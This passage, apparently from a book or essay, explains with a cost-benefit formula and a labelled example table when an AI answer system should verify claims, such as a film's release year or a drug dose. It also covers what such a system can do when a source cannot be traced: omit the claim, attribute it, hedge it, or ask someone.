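A sensible system would check a layer only when the expected loss it avoids exceeds the cost of the check. That cost includes the good answers that the check wrongly blocks. So the system should check when

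p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × a × W

The benefit of checking a layer depends on p, the probability that the layer contains an error that would change the answer; d, the chance that the check catches it; and L, the loss that catching it would prevent. The drawbacks depend on c, the cost of the check; a, the chance that it rejects a sound layer; and W, the loss from withholding a good answer. The figures below are invented for two users, one curious about the year a film came out and the other asking how much of a drug to take.

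| | Film's release year | Drug dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of an error (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of catching it (d) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss prevented by catching it (L) | 10 cents | $10,000 |
| Price of the check (c) | 0.5 cents | $10, for a pharmacist's time |
| Chance of rejecting a sound layer (a) | 5% | 5% |
| Loss from withholding a good answer (W) | 2 cents | $20 |
| Expected loss avoided | 0.4 cents | $80 |
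| Full cost of checking | about 0.6 cents | about $11 |

The system should check the dose but not the film, even though the drug source is five times less likely to be wrong than the film source.

The same calculation shows when to stop checking. If the dose passes the pharmacist's check, the probability of an error falls from 1% to about 0.2%. A second check of the same quality would cost $11 and avoid an expected loss of about $17, so it is worth doing. If the dose passes that too, a third check would avoid an expected loss of less than $4, so the system should stop. This assumes that each check could catch errors that the earlier ones missed. Looking up the dose again in the same reference book, for example, would add almost nothing.

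A check can be worthwhile even when the subject is trivial. If the only source for a claim is a new page by the person it flatters, as with the hot-dog ranking, the chance of an error might be 50%. A half-cent search would then avoid an expected loss of 4 cents. Checks can also be worthwhile for popular questions, because a system can store the result. If a thousand people ask about the same film, the full cost of the check falls to about 0.1 cents per answer, less than the 0.4 cents it saves.

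The formula is weak because nobody knows p for a particular page. An operator could estimate p for broad classes of claims by testing a sample, but attackers will look for classes the operator believes are safe. L is also easy to set too low, because the person harmed may not be the user. An answer that falsely calls a baker a thief harms the baker, though the user may lose nothing.

### When a layer cannot be traced

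A check may be impossible even when it would be worth the effort. Suppose the second site names no source for the number 12 and the system can't find one. The system can then leave the number out, attribute it to the site, state it with a warning, or ask somebody.

*Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that turns biomedical papers into recommendations and excludes any recommendation it can't link to a claim in at least one paper. When several papers make the same claim, it merges the copies and keeps a record of every paper. This exclusion does little harm because papers have stable identifiers, so a missing link probably indicates a fault in the system. However, a link to a paper doesn't trace the claim to the patients studied, and two papers about the same trial would still appear as two sources. On the open web, where broken chains are normal, the same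 policy would leave many users without an answer and unaware that one site had a number.

Attribution preserves that lead but leaves the reader to check it. This works for a journalist who is about to call the factory, but not for software that reads only the figure.

A hedge is more useful if it specifies what information is missing, as "it doesn't say who counted" did for the worker's sister. "About 12 people may have been injured" is worse than the original claim because it makes the number vaguer without explaining the doubt. If a system adds the same warning to every answer from the web, readers will probably learn to skip it, including on the one answer in twenty where it matters.

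Asking takes the most time of any choice, and it works only if the system asks someone who might know. The insurer's employee can telephone the hospital before the software pays a claim, and the delay may do very little harm compared with a wrong payment. Asking users to approve a number they came to find out would only shift the blame to them. If the system can't trace a drug dose, it should leave out the number and send the user to a pharmacist, because someone who reads "one site says 50 milligrams" may take 50 milligrams.
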